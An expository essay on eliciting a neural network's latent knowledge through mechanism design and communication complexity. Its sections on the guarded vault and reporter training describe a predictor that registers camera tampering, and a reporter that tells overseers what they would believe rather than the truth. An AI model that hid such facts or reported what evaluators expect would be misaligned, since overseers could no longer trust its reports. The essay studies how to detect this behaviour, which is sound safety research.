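# Communication limits on reporting a neural network's latent knowledge

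## The revelation principle and what a direct report asks for

A trained neural network often holds information that the people relying on it lack. For instance, a network trained only to predict the next frame of a video may represent where objects are and how fast they move. AI safety researchers call such information latent knowledge and look for ways to make a network report it. Economists met a similar problem decades earlier. Buyers, workers and taxpayers know things about themselves that a seller, an employer or a government would like to know, and they may gain by keeping quiet or lying. Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies rules under which such people, each acting in their own interest, still bring about a good result.

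The revelation principle, the central theorem of mechanism design, is that any outcome a rule can achieve can also be achieved by a rule that asks everyone to report all they privately know and makes the truth their best reply. Applied to neural networks, this suggests that an overseer (the person or weaker system that must judge a network's answers) loses nothing by aiming for one complete and honest report. But a network's private information is an enormous array of numbers, and the overseer and the network may have no common language in which to state it. How much that matters depends on the theorem's assumptions.

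### A sale by sealed bid

Suppose Ana would pay up to 80 for a painting and Ben up to 60, and neither knows the other's limit. Each hands in a sealed bid. Brown University's lecture notes *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* (2025) use an unusual auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays twice the second-highest bid.

Each bidder's private information, here a single number, is the bidder's *type*. The bid is a *message*. The *outcome* is the winner and the price, and the *mechanism* is the rule that sets which messages people may send and which outcome follows from them. Leonid Hurwicz, whose work founded the field, described a mechanism as a communication system, according to *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' scientific background to the economics prize he shared that year.

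Ana should bid 40. The price she faces is twice Ben's bid, so by bidding half her limit she wins exactly when that price is below 80. A higher bid could only make her win at a price above her limit, and a lower one could only make her lose at a price below it. By the same reasoning Ben bids 30, and Ana buys the painting for 60. Their two strategies form an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither gains by changing strategy alone. This equilibrium is stronger than the definition requires, because bidding half the limit is a *dominant* strategy, one that is best whatever the other person does. In many mechanisms the best message depends on the others' types, and economists then use a *Bayesian* equilibrium, in which each strategy is best on average, given what the participants believe about one another.

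In a *direct* mechanism, the message is a report of the type itself; all other mechanisms are *indirect*. A direct mechanism is *incentive compatible* if telling the truth is an equilibrium.

Asking people for their types does not by itself produce honest answers. Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), gives an example. An object is worth either 0 or 80 to its seller and either 20 or 100 to a buyer, all with even odds. A mediator asks both for their values and, whenever the buyer's reported value is higher, recommends a sale at the price halfway between the two. A seller whose true value is 0 earns 10 or 50 by answering honestly, 30 on average. If he claims 80, he sells only when the buyer's value is 100, but at a price of 90, so he earns 45 on average and has an incentive to lie.

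Myerson then fixes the plan. When only one of the two is eager to trade, the mediator allows the sale with probability 5/6, at a price that gives the eager party a gain of 20. An eager party now expects to gain 33.33 whether it reports honestly or lies, so honesty is a best reply. However, one time in twelve the mediator blocks a sale that would have benefited both.

### The principle and its proof

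The revelation principle is the claim that an incentive-compatible direct mechanism can reproduce any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism. Allan Gibbard formulated the first version in 1973. Several economists then extended it independently, and Myerson formulated the most general version, which also covers hidden actions and mechanisms with several stages.

The proof takes a few lines. Let *g* be the rule that turns a message into an outcome, and let *u*(*x*, *t*) be the worth of outcome *x* to an agent of type *t*. In equilibrium an agent of type *t* sends some message *m*(*t*). Since that is its best message, it does at least as well as the message that any other type *t′* would send:

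*u*(*g*(*m*(*t*)), *t*) ≥ *u*(*g*(*m*(*t′*)), *t*)

Now the designer announces a new rule. The agent reports a type, true or false, and the designer plays the old game on the agent's behalf, sending the message that the reported type would have sent. A report of *t′* therefore leads to the outcome *h*(*t′*) = *g*(*m*(*t′*)). Writing *h* into the inequality gives

*u*(*h*(*t*), *t*) ≥ *u*(*h*(*t′*), *t*)

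which is exactly the condition for truth to be the best report. An honest agent also gets the same outcome as before. With several agents the inequality holds for each of them in turn, as long as the others keep to their equilibrium strategies.

In the auction, Ana reports 80 and Ben 60, the machine enters bids of 40 and 30 for them, and Ana pays 60. The person with the highest report pays the second-highest report, so in terms of reports this is a second-price auction. The bidders no longer need to shade their bids, since "the mechanism lies for them", as the Brown notes put it.

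The revelation principle is mainly a tool for theorists. Nobody can search every possible auction, vote and negotiation, but a theorist can find the best direct mechanism and then translate it into something people would use. If no truthful direct mechanism reaches a goal, no other procedure will reach it in equilibrium either. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that economists do not intend direct mechanisms to describe real institutions. It adds that the principle guarantees that one equilibrium has the desired outcome, but the same mechanism may have other equilibria with worse outcomes.

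The revelation principle concerns only which outcomes are attainable. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that the principle does not guarantee that the truthful direct mechanism is simple, fast or computable.

### What the proof takes for granted

The construction replaces the message *m*(*t*) with the type *t*. In the sealed-bid sale both are single numbers, so the replacement is easy to overlook. In general, the type can be much longer than the message.

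An ascending auction shows the difference even in a small case. The auctioneer raises the price one unit at a time and asks at each step who is still interested. Ben drops out at 61 and Ana wins at that price. She has answered only yes-or-no questions, so the auctioneer never learns whether her limit was 62 or 6,000. In the direct version, she would have to report the exact figure. The gap is much larger when many objects are on sale, because a bidder may value every combination differently. Segal (2006) notes in *Communication in Economic Mechanisms* that the number of such values is exponential in the number of objects. For thirty objects it passes one billion, and the proof of the revelation principle does not count the communication needed to report them.

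It also needs a common language, a requirement that is easy to miss because it is built into the definitions. *Stable Mechanisms* (2026) defines a direct mechanism as one in which the set of allowed messages is the same as the set of types. The designer must therefore be able to write down every possible type, and the agent and designer must mean the same thing by each one. This is trivial when the type is a price limit, since everyone understands the number 80 the same way.

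To play the agent's strategy, the designer must know it and be able to compute it for any reported type. Outside the dominant-strategy case, the strategy depends on what the agents believe about each other, and *Stable Mechanisms* points out that a naive use of the principle fails when those prior beliefs are unknown. Even when the designer knows everything it needs, the calculation may be too heavy. This objection has had its own literature since at least Conitzer and Sandholm's *Computational criticisms of the revelation principle* (2004). Larson and Sandholm also observe in *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation* that in many settings agents do not know their own preferences in advance and must spend resources working them out, so an agent may not have a complete type to report.

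Finally, the designer must use reports only as promised. Ana tells the truth because she trusts that 80 will be used only to place a bid of 40. A seller who saw the number and then asked for 79 would teach her to lie next time. Myerson's version of the theorem relies on a trustworthy mediator who hears from each person separately and in confidence. Confidence matters because, in his repaired plan, a seller who overheard that the buyer was eager could earn about 67 by lying, against 50 by being honest. *Incentive compatibility and the Revelation Principle* (badger, 2014), an introduction for non-economists on the forum LessWrong, lists much the same reasons why people seldom use direct mechanisms in practice: types too complex to communicate easily, worries about privacy, and operators who may change the rules afterwards.

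The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) lists communication limits, computational limits and the designer's limited commitment among the main topics in economists' work on mechanism design over the past two decades.

### The guarded vault

The problem of getting a neural network to report its latent knowledge took its present form in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a document from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation. It describes an imaginary vault that protects a diamond with so many sensors and moving parts that no person can operate it, so an AI system does. The system's main component is a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. The system searches many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage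 looks good to people.

Some of those sequences keep the diamond safe, while others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera and look just as good on film. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives a simple example in which a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens.

More cameras help only until a plan defeats those as well. Christiano and colleagues observe that to predict the footage correctly after the camera has stopped showing the room, the predictor must in some form have registered the tampering. They say, with cautious quotation marks, that it "knows" a fact that would change the overseers' judgment and that the footage conceals. They ask how to train the model to report such facts.

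An obvious approach is to give the predictor a second output, a *reporter*, which draws on the same internal computation and answers questions in plain language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. People can train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, but this does not ensure that it stays honest in the hard ones, because a reporter that has only learned to say what a human evaluator would believe does equally well on the simple cases. When ARC announced the document, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between the AI's model of the world and a human's.

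*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) makes explicit that "latent" here means hidden from whoever is asking, who may still have access to the data. In one of its examples, a drone streams its laser-scanner readings to a human operator, who sees every point but can't interpret them, while the drone's software infers the shapes of the objects around it. Developers are in much the same position with a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. They can save all of them and still not know whether the diamond is there.

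The overseers of the vault want very little information. If the honest answer to the question about the diamond is "no", they reject the plan, and Christiano and colleagues stress that the overseers need not understand how the tampering worked or anything else about the AI's "mental state". *Eliciting latent knowledge* supposes that a predictor might represent the room by recording what is at each position. For a room ten metres square and three metres high, a report of that representation at one-centimetre resolution would cover 300 million positions. The overseers might distinguish only three locations for the diamond: in the vault, in a robber's bag, or out of the country. In a talk of the same name, Christiano went further and held that eliciting only the most straightforward facts, those where there is little doubt what the model knows or how to put it to a human, would go much of the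 way towards safe deployment.

### The argument in five premises

Applied to a neural network, with the model as agent and the overseer as designer, the revelation principle becomes the opening step of an argument against full reports:

1. A truthful direct mechanism can match the outcome of any other mechanism.
2. A direct mechanism asks for the agent's whole type.
3. A model's type is too large to report.
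4. Model and overseer share no language in which the model could state it.
5. Indirect protocols, such as a series of questions or a debate between two models, can obtain what the overseer needs for far less.

Premise 1 is the revelation principle, which extends to AI agents at least in theory. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) proves a version for AI agents in which each type can send only certain reports.

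Two things change when the agent is a network, and the first is the means of payment. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) examines agents that inflate their reports to win approval to act autonomously. A truthful direct mechanism with the same outcome exists, but it charges the agent, on approval, exactly what the autonomy is worth to it. An agent cannot make that payment if it has no budget and its rewards come from earlier training.

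The other is the agent's goals. Friedl and colleagues note that a mechanism designer takes those goals as given and arranges the situation around them, so an auctioneer must actually hand over the painting. Developers shape a network's goals through training, and they want honest answers later, when no reward follows. Even if truth is the network's best reply during training, that does not settle whether its honesty will carry over to new situations.

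The revelation principle assumes that reports of any length use no resources and that the designer understands them. If premises 3 and 4 are true, the first and second assumptions fail, respectively, so the principle is still true but does not apply. A designer who cannot receive *t*, or cannot read it, cannot compute *m*(*t*) on the agent's behalf, as the proof requires. The overseer then loses the guarantee that a full report does as well as anything else.

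Losing that guarantee does not establish premise 5, which needs its own evidence. The limits in premises 3 and 4 may also hamper indirect protocols. Even the single question about the diamond works only if the reporter and the overseer mean the same thing by "diamond" and "pedestal", though a complete report would need a much larger shared vocabulary.

Premises 2 and 3 also depend on what the type includes. If all that matters is whether the diamond is in the vault, one could define the type as that fact alone. A direct report would then be one bit long, and premise 3 would be false. But the overseer must know beforehand which bit to ask for. An overseer who asks only whether the camera is working can get an honest "yes" even if the diamond has been replaced with a fake.

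## What counts as a model's type, and how large it is

An economist who models an auction defines a bidder's type as the highest price the bidder would pay. No one defines a neural network's type in this way, so a request to report everything it knows could refer to its weights, its internal state on one input, its beliefs about the world, or its answers to every possible question. The resulting reports would be very different.

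### Four candidates

The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. The network's owner could report them by copying a file. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model with 8 billion parameters, or weights, that takes up about 32 gigabytes (256 billion bits). The file is the same whatever input the network is processing. It may encode a good deal about how cameras and thieves behave, but without today's footage it cannot show whether the diamond is still in the vault.

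The internal state, meaning the activations on one input, depends on the footage. If the predictor has registered the tampering, as Christiano and colleagues argue it must, the activations should contain some trace of it. A report of the internal state would list every activation. The list would be little use without the weights, because the effect of each activation depends on what later stages of the network do with it.

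In economics, a person's type is largely what she believes and wants, so a network's beliefs may seem the most natural candidate for its type. Friedl and colleagues represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has a probability rule. In one example, an AI weather reporter receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind but has to infer sunshine from them. A report of its beliefs would be the whole diagram with its probabilities.

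Such a report can be short. Forty yes-or-no variables have more than a trillion possible combinations, and a full list would need a probability for each. If no variable depends directly on more than three others, the diagram needs at most eight probabilities per variable, or 320 in all. The report is even shorter if the agent gives only its best guesses. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the value that the agent considers most probable ("the sun is shining"), without its probability.

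It is hard to get such a diagram out of a real network. Friedl and colleagues rely on a theorem by Richens and Everitt, which holds that an agent able to act optimally under every change in its environment must have learned the environment's causal structure. That gives some reason to think that very capable agents have something like a causal model. But the theorem covers only agents whose decisions affect nothing except their own reward, and it does not show where in the activations the model is. Philosophers also disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs. Some treat a belief as a kind of internal representation, while others define it by how the believer behaves.

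A table of answers to every possible question would avoid that dispute, because nobody would need to look inside the network. But the table would be too long to write out. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a small vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, there are 2¹¹⁰, or about 10³³, strings of ten tokens, and even the small share that make sense would be far too many to list. A worse problem is that the table would record what the network outputs, which may not match what it knows. If training has produced a reporter that gives the answers a human evaluator would believe to be true, every entry about a well-hidden theft will be false, even if the activations clearly register the theft.

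### Reading the state aloud

Of the four, the internal state is the one whose size is easiest to work out. Take a language model that keeps 4,096 numbers for each token at each of 32 layers (successive stages of computation), roughly the dimensions of a model with 8 billion parameters. Give it a text of 1,000 tokens, a page or two, and store each number in 16 bits:

4,096 × 32 × 1,000 × 16 = 2,097,152,000 bits

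That is about 2.1 billion bits, or 262 megabytes. The figure is an underestimate because it leaves out the intermediate results within each layer.

A computer copies 262 megabytes in moments, but people convey information much more slowly. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) found in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* that speech carries about 39 bits per second on average, with little difference between languages. The 17 languages they studied carry between 5 and 8 bits per syllable, according to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary from CNRS, the French national research centre. Five bits is the information in a choice among 32 equally likely syllables. The overall rates are similar because speakers tend to utter more syllables per second in languages that carry less information per syllable.

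At 39 bits per second, reading out the state behind that page or two would take about 54 million seconds, or 1.7 years without a pause. Someone who could take in information ten times as fast would still need two months. The real time would be longer, because 39 bits per second is the rate of speech between people who share a language, and nobody could follow a list of 131 million numbers that fast.

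### Why raw size is only an upper limit

A long report can contain little information. The weights and the input text together determine every activation, so for anyone who has the weights, the 2.1 billion bits contain no more information than the text. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each token takes 17 bits and the whole text takes 17,000 bits, which a person could convey in a little over seven minutes.

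The state also contains no less information than the text. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that in transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, two different texts almost surely lead to different internal states at the last token. The proof takes any two texts and treats the distance between their final states as a function of the weights. Because the network's components are smooth in a strong sense (real-analytic), so is this function, which means it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of negligible size. The paper rules out the first case by constructing weights that give the two texts different states. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore avoid the negligible set with probability one, and training by gradient descent does not move them into it.

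Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and never found two texts with the same state. Their algorithm recovers the exact text from the states at all positions. It tries candidate tokens for the first position until one produces the recorded state, then does the same for each later position in order.

The theorem assumes that activations are exact numbers, so it can fail when they are rounded. At 16 bits per number, the state at the last token takes 65,536 bits, so it has at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible values. There are 2⁶⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 4,000 tokens, so some of them must share a final state, though the chance of encountering such a pair is tiny.

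The weights also take more bits to store than the information they hold. Morris and colleagues estimated how much a network can hold by training language models on random sequences of tokens. These sequences have no pattern to learn, so a network can predict them only by memorising them. The better it predicts the data, the fewer bits are needed to encode it, and the number of bits saved measures how much the network has memorised. As the training set grows, this number rises and then levels off at the network's capacity, which they estimate at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

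Storing the parameters more precisely made little difference to capacity, which was 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers. Doubling the file size therefore increased capacity by only 9%. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits, a ninth of its 32 gigabytes.

Most other estimates are of the same order of magnitude. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits of knowledge, which Allen-Zhu and Li judged to be more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain. Reading that much aloud would take more than eleven years. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026), Tan, Du and Feng repeated the random-sequence test and measured 3.95 bits per parameter when they trained all the weights of a small model.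 Adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a frozen network, stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a lower figure, about 0.8 bits per parameter, for another family of small transformers.

Part of the spread comes from how long the networks were trained. Tan and colleagues got readings 14% to 34% lower when they stopped training after 16,000 steps instead of 256,000. Measurements taken after short training runs therefore underestimate what a network can hold.

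Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute that capacity grows in proportion to size. They trained networks on random facts for up to 40,000 passes through the data and found that the width needed to memorise them all grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. A one-layer network 19 numbers wide was enough for 49,920 facts. However, each entity in the data had its own token, and the embedding table, which stores a vector for each token, made up 99% of the parameters at that size. When Basareh and colleagues count every parameter, they get 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for the larger datasets, with signs of levelling off. A few bits per parameter is therefore still a fair rule for sizing a report.

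Such a report can also be compressed only so far. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) separates skills, which better training can pack into fewer parameters, from arbitrary facts, which it can't. For example, if an institution is known only to have been founded in the last 500 years, specifying the exact year takes about 9 bits, and reasoning can't determine it. Li tested open-weight models (those whose developers publish the weights) on obscure facts and found that larger models knew more, while newer models of the same size did no better. This suggests that improved training will not shrink the factual part of a full report much, though the method is coarse, with an error of about threefold in either direction when used to estimate a model's size. The largest open-weight model in Li's sample had 1,600 billion parameters. At 2 to 4 bits each, reading out its full capacity would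 take 2,600 to 5,200 years.

These figures measure how much a network can store, which is far more than an overseer would want. A type includes only private knowledge that bears on the decision, and founding years, for example, are mostly public. The capacity tests also leave out general patterns. When Morris and colleagues trained networks on real text rather than random sequences, the networks memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then began to learn reusable patterns instead.

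The table of answers is the extreme case of a long report with little information. A short program could generate all 10³³ entries by running the network on every question, so the table contains hardly more information than the weights and the input.

### Holding a copy and understanding it

This raises a serious objection to premise 3, the claim that a model's type is too large to report. A network's developers have its weights and usually the input as well, so they can rerun it and get all 2.1 billion bits of its activations. They can also ask it any question and record the answer. Communication complexity counts the bits that parties must exchange to settle a question, and by that measure the developers need no more bits from the network. The auctioneer could learn Ana's limit of 80 only from her, whereas developers can read a network's internal state directly, so a theorem about persuading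 people to disclose private information seems not to apply.

The objection is right that a network's state is small enough, in bits, to transmit to its own developers. But having a copy of the state doesn't mean they can use it. The product of two large primes, for example, contains all the information needed to determine them, yet finding them may take longer than anyone can wait. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes the same point about GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Each set of final-layer states comes from exactly one text, and the difficulty is computing that text efficiently.

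Overseers who have saved every activation are in a similar position. The answer about the diamond may be in the data, but they lack the reading time, computing power and understanding to extract it. Money can buy more computing power and, to some extent, more readers, but understanding is harder to buy because it may depend on concepts that nobody has worked out yet. Friedl and colleagues capture only part of this gap. In their framework, an AI can know more than its overseer because it observes more or has a better model of the world, but they assume that everyone uses their own model optimally, which no human overseer does.

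So premise 3 holds for developers only in a weaker form, as a limit on what they can read and understand. Theorems that count the bits exchanged apply to developers only if the bits counted are the ones a person reads.

Communication is again strictly limited when the network has observed something that the overseer has not. An AI agent might work through a million tokens of a client's documents on a machine that keeps no logs. At 17 bits a token, that is 17 million bits of input, or about five days of continuous speech, and no one can reconstruct the agent's state without that input. The same problem arises with a drone whose radio link is too slow to send its sensor readings home. Good logs would remove the limit in both cases, but the overseer would still have to understand the network's state.

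The limits apply again to overseers who do not have the weights, such as customers and outside auditors of a closed model. As Li points out, the companies behind such models do not even disclose how many parameters they have. An auditor who knew the input would still lack 2.1 billion bits of internal state for each text of 1,000 tokens. The company could instead hand over the weights once. At 16 bits each, 8 billion parameters take 128 billion bits, as much as the states on 61 such texts, and the auditor could then compute every state without further messages. The obstacle is mostly commercial, because the company has its own reasons to keep the weights secret. The party with private information and an incentive to withhold it is therefore a firm, which is much closer to the situation economists had in mind.

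### Asking another AI to read the state

If the overseers' reading time is the bottleneck, perhaps another AI system could read the activations and write a summary. Researchers have built systems that turn activations into text. A ten-second report that the diamond was gone would save the overseers 1.7 years of listening.

Overseers would then have to decide whether to believe the summary. The summariser is also a neural network, with activations just as long and as hard to interpret, and its summary might reflect something other than the state it was supposed to read. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this. On factual questions used in earlier tests of such systems, a model that saw only the input text did about as well as the better of two methods that read the activations. When the describing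 model knew things that the model under study did not, its descriptions often reflected its own knowledge. An overseer could therefore read an accurate account of the vault and learn nothing about what the predictor had registered.

Training the summariser to be honest is hard for the same reason as training the original reporter, because people can check its summaries only where they already know the answer. The summariser must also choose what to leave out, and a summary that is entirely true may still omit a fact the overseers need.

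A summariser could still be easier to trust than the network it reads, because it might be smaller and have a narrower job, and developers could test it on networks in which they had planted a known fact. Those are real advantages if the planted facts resemble the ones that matter. But these tests give evidence of the summariser's honesty about facts people chose to plant, and the vault's overseers are worried about a kind of tampering they have not thought of.

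## Communication complexity and the least a protocol must exchange

Premise 5 of the argument is that a series of questions or a debate can obtain what the overseer needs with far fewer bits than a full report. A single protocol that uses few bits would prove this for a given question. Disproving it would require showing that every possible protocol needs many bits. Communication complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, provides proofs of that kind, and economists have used them to study when an auctioneer can do without learning everything the bidders know.

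### Yao's model

Andrew Yao introduced the study of communication complexity in *Some complexity questions related to distributive computing* (1979). Two parties each hold an input that the other cannot see, and they want to answer a question that depends on both inputs. They exchange bits according to a protocol, a rule agreed in advance that determines who sends the next bit and what it will be, given the sender's own input and the bits already sent. A protocol's worst-case length is the number of bits it uses on the pair of inputs that requires the most. The communication complexity of the question is the smallest worst-case length of any protocol that answers correctly on every pair.

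Suppose Ana and Ben each have a whole number and want to know whether the sum is odd. Ana sends one bit to tell Ben whether her number is odd, and Ben can then work out the answer, however long the numbers are. Yao gave this as an example of a question that takes very little communication. Under the more usual definition, the answer must be clear from the exchange itself, so Ben sends the answer as a second bit.

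The model leaves out most of what makes communication difficult in practice. Umans's lecture slides, *Communication Complexity*, list its assumptions: the two parties cooperate, both know the question beforehand, and only communication counts, not time or memory. *Simulation Theorems via Pseudorandom Properties* (2017) adds that they have unlimited computing power. If answering a question still takes a lot of communication under these conditions, the reason is that the information is split between the two parties.

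### Comparing two short strings

Ana and Ben now hold two bits each and want to know whether their strings are the same. Ana could send both her bits and Ben could announce the answer, for a total of three bits. Can they do it with two?

| | Ben has 00 | Ben has 01 | Ben has 10 | Ben has 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana has 00** | same | different | different | different |
| **Ana has 01** | different | same | different | different |
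| **Ana has 10** | different | different | same | different |
| **Ana has 11** | different | different | different | same |

If a protocol produces the same exchange when Ana and Ben both hold 00 as when they both hold 01, it gives the wrong answer when Ana holds 00 and Ben holds 01. Ana sees only her own string and the bits sent so far, so she sends what she would send if both held 00. Ben likewise sends what he would send if both held 01. The exchange is therefore the same as in the two matching cases, and the protocol answers "same" even though the strings differ.

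Each of the four matching pairs therefore needs its own exchange, and the pairs that differ need at least one more. Two bits allow only four different exchanges, so three bits is the minimum.

Computer scientists describe this using rectangles. The input pairs that lead to a given exchange always form a rectangle, meaning a set of rows crossed with a set of columns, which need not be adjacent. If the rectangle contains the cells (00, 00) and (01, 01), it must also contain (00, 01) and (01, 00). In a correct protocol, all the cells in a rectangle must have the same answer. A *fooling set* is a collection of input pairs with the same answer, no two of which can share a rectangle whose cells all have that answer. Here, the four cells on the diagonal form a fooling set.

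The argument works for strings of any length. As *Infinite Communication Complexity and KW Games* (2026) explains, the matching pairs of *n*-bit strings form a fooling set of size 2ⁿ, so a protocol must divide the table into at least 2ⁿ + 1 rectangles. Since *c* bits produce at most 2ᶜ different exchanges, comparing the strings takes at least *n* + 1 bits. Ana can do no better than send her whole string and receive a one-bit answer. According to the lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), lower bounds in the field generally come down to proving that it takes many rectangles to cover a table.

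Ana and Ben can exchange far less if they accept a tiny chance of error. Suppose they both see the same coin tosses and use them to choose a random set of positions in their strings. Each then works out whether their string has an odd or even number of ones in those positions. If the strings are the same, the results always agree, and if the strings differ, the results disagree half the time. If Ana sends forty such results, each from a fresh random set, the chance that Ben misses a difference is less than one in a trillion.

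An auditor could use this randomized method to check that a company is running the model the auditor examined. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the method would take 41 bits, while a check that never fails would take 128 billion. Both figures assume that the company follows the protocol honestly.

Some problems require a lot of communication even with randomness. In set disjointness, each party holds a set drawn from *n* possible elements, and they want to know whether the two sets share an element. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) notes that the number of bits they must exchange grows at least in proportion to *n*, even when they can use randomness and are sometimes wrong.

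### Finding an answer and verifying one

Suppose someone who can see both inputs announces an answer and a short proof. Ana checks the proof against her input, Ben checks it against his, and each accepts or rejects it. Economists call this the verification scenario, and computer scientists call it nondeterministic communication.

Two texts of 17,000 bits each can be proved different with 16 bits, which are enough to give one position where they differ and which text has a 1 there. Proving that they are the same takes 17,000 bits, because the fooling-set argument still applies and each of the 2¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ matching pairs needs its own message.

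No such all-seeing helper exists, but verification is useful to theorists because it never takes more communication than finding the answer. The helper could always read out the whole exchange Ana and Ben would have had, and each of them could confirm their own part. Any lower bound on verification is therefore also a lower bound on every protocol for finding the answer, no matter how many rounds of questions it has.

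Segal observes that finding an answer can take exponentially more communication than verifying it, but no more than that. If proofs are *b* bits long, there are at most 2ᵇ of them, so *N* parties can find an answer by each saying yes or no to every proof, which takes *N* × 2ᵇ bits.

### Selling one painting

Segal applies these ideas to an auction with a single object. Suppose Ana and Ben each value a painting at 0, 1, 2 or 3, and it should go to whoever values it more. If both report their values, they send four bits. If Ana reports hers and Ben then announces who should have the painting, they send three. An ascending auction, in which they take turns saying "stop" or "raise", also takes up to three bits, but it may end after one.

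The shortest protocol takes two bits. Ana says whether her value is low (0 or 1) or high (2 or 3), and Ben announces the winner. If she says "low", he takes the painting unless his own value is 0. If she says "high", he takes it only if his value is 3. The painting always goes to the person who values it more, or to either of them if they tie, even though Ben never learns Ana's exact value.

Every protocol needs at least two bits, because the four ties form a fooling set. If, for example, the exchange were the same when both values are 1 as when both are 2, it would also be the same when Ana's is 2 and Ben's is 1, and when Ana's is 1 and Ben's is 2. The same person would then win the painting in both of these last two cases, which is wrong in one of them.

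The least informative proof that Ben should get the painting is a price that Ben is willing to pay and Ana is not willing to exceed. Segal shows that any exchange of messages that settles who should have the painting contains enough information to work out such a price, even if nobody mentioned one.

Communication complexity gives precise form to an old idea in economics. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central board could collect all the knowledge scattered among individuals, and that prices sum up the part they need to coordinate. In the 1970s Leonid Hurwicz, and separately Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter, proved a version of this for economies with divisible goods and convex preferences: market prices verify an efficient allocation using the fewest real numbers of any mechanism that meets a continuity condition. For *N* people and *L* goods, the minimum is *N*(*L* − 1) numbers,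 or 40 for ten people and five goods, while a full description of even one person's preferences could take infinitely many.

### Selling many items at once

The savings can disappear when the items are indivisible and their values depend on one another. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, studied auctions in which a bidder may value every combination of *L* items differently. A full report then consists of 2ᴸ − 1 numbers, one for each nonempty combination, or more than a billion for thirty items. Auction designers had proposed many procedures that ask bidders about only a few combinations at a time, hoping to find an efficient allocation (one with the greatest total value) with much less communication. Nisan and Segal wanted to know whether this was possible.

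Their first theorem is that any protocol that always finds an efficient allocation also reveals prices that support it. These prices may differ for each bidder and each combination of items. They support an allocation if each bidder likes their own share best at those prices and no other allocation would bring the seller more revenue.

After any completed exchange, several valuations of Ana's will usually be consistent with the bits she sent. For each combination of items, we can set the extra price to the most she could gain, under any of these valuations, by swapping her share for that combination. She then has no reason to want a swap, whatever her real valuation is.

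Ben's prices are set the same way. Because the consistent inputs form a rectangle, the Ana and the Ben with the most to gain from any other allocation could occur together. The chosen allocation must be efficient for that pair too, so the extra prices for the other allocation cannot add up to more than zero. The seller therefore cannot earn more by changing the allocation, and the prices support the chosen one.

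The second part of the argument shows how much information those prices can contain. Suppose there are two items, a table and a set of chairs. Ana would pay 3 for the table, 4 for the chairs and 10 for both. Nisan and Segal give Ben a *dual* valuation, in which each combination is worth what Ana would lose if she had everything and gave that combination up. Ben therefore values the table at 6 (10 minus 4), the chairs at 7 (10 minus 3) and both at 10. Every possible allocation is now worth exactly 10 in total:

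| Allocation | Value to Ana | Value to Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana gets both | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Ana gets the table, Ben the chairs | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Ana gets the chairs, Ben the table | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Ben gets both | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Because all the allocations are tied, even the smallest change in either valuation can decide which is best. Suppose Ana would instead pay 5 for the table, with her other values unchanged. In Ben's new dual valuation, the chairs are worth 5 and his other values are unchanged. If the exchange were the same for the original pair of valuations and the new pair, then by the rectangle argument it would also be the same for Ana's new valuation with Ben's original one, and for Ana's original valuation with Ben's new one.

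For the new Ana and the original Ben, giving her the table and him the chairs is worth 12 and every other allocation is worth 10, so an efficient protocol must choose that split. For the original Ana and the new Ben, the same split is worth only 8 and every other allocation is still worth 10, so an efficient protocol must choose a different one. The two pairs therefore need different exchanges.

This works for any two valuations *v* and *v′* that Ana might have. Let *d*(*S*) = *v′*(*S*) − *v*(*S*) for each combination *S*. In one mixed case, the total value of giving *S* to Ana and the rest to Ben is a constant plus *d*(*S*), and in the other it is a constant minus *d*(*S*). An allocation that is best in both cases must both maximize and minimize *d*, which is possible only if *d* is the same for every combination. Since *d* is zero for the empty combination, it is zero for all of them, so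 the two valuations are identical.

Each valuation Ana could have therefore needs its own exchange, and telling them all apart takes as many bits as a full report of her valuation. When values are real numbers, the message must contain at least 2ᴸ − 1 real numbers. With two bidders this minimum is enough, because Ana can report her full valuation and Ben can then announce the best allocation. Nisan and Segal left the exact minimum open for more than two bidders, but it is at least one bidder's full report.

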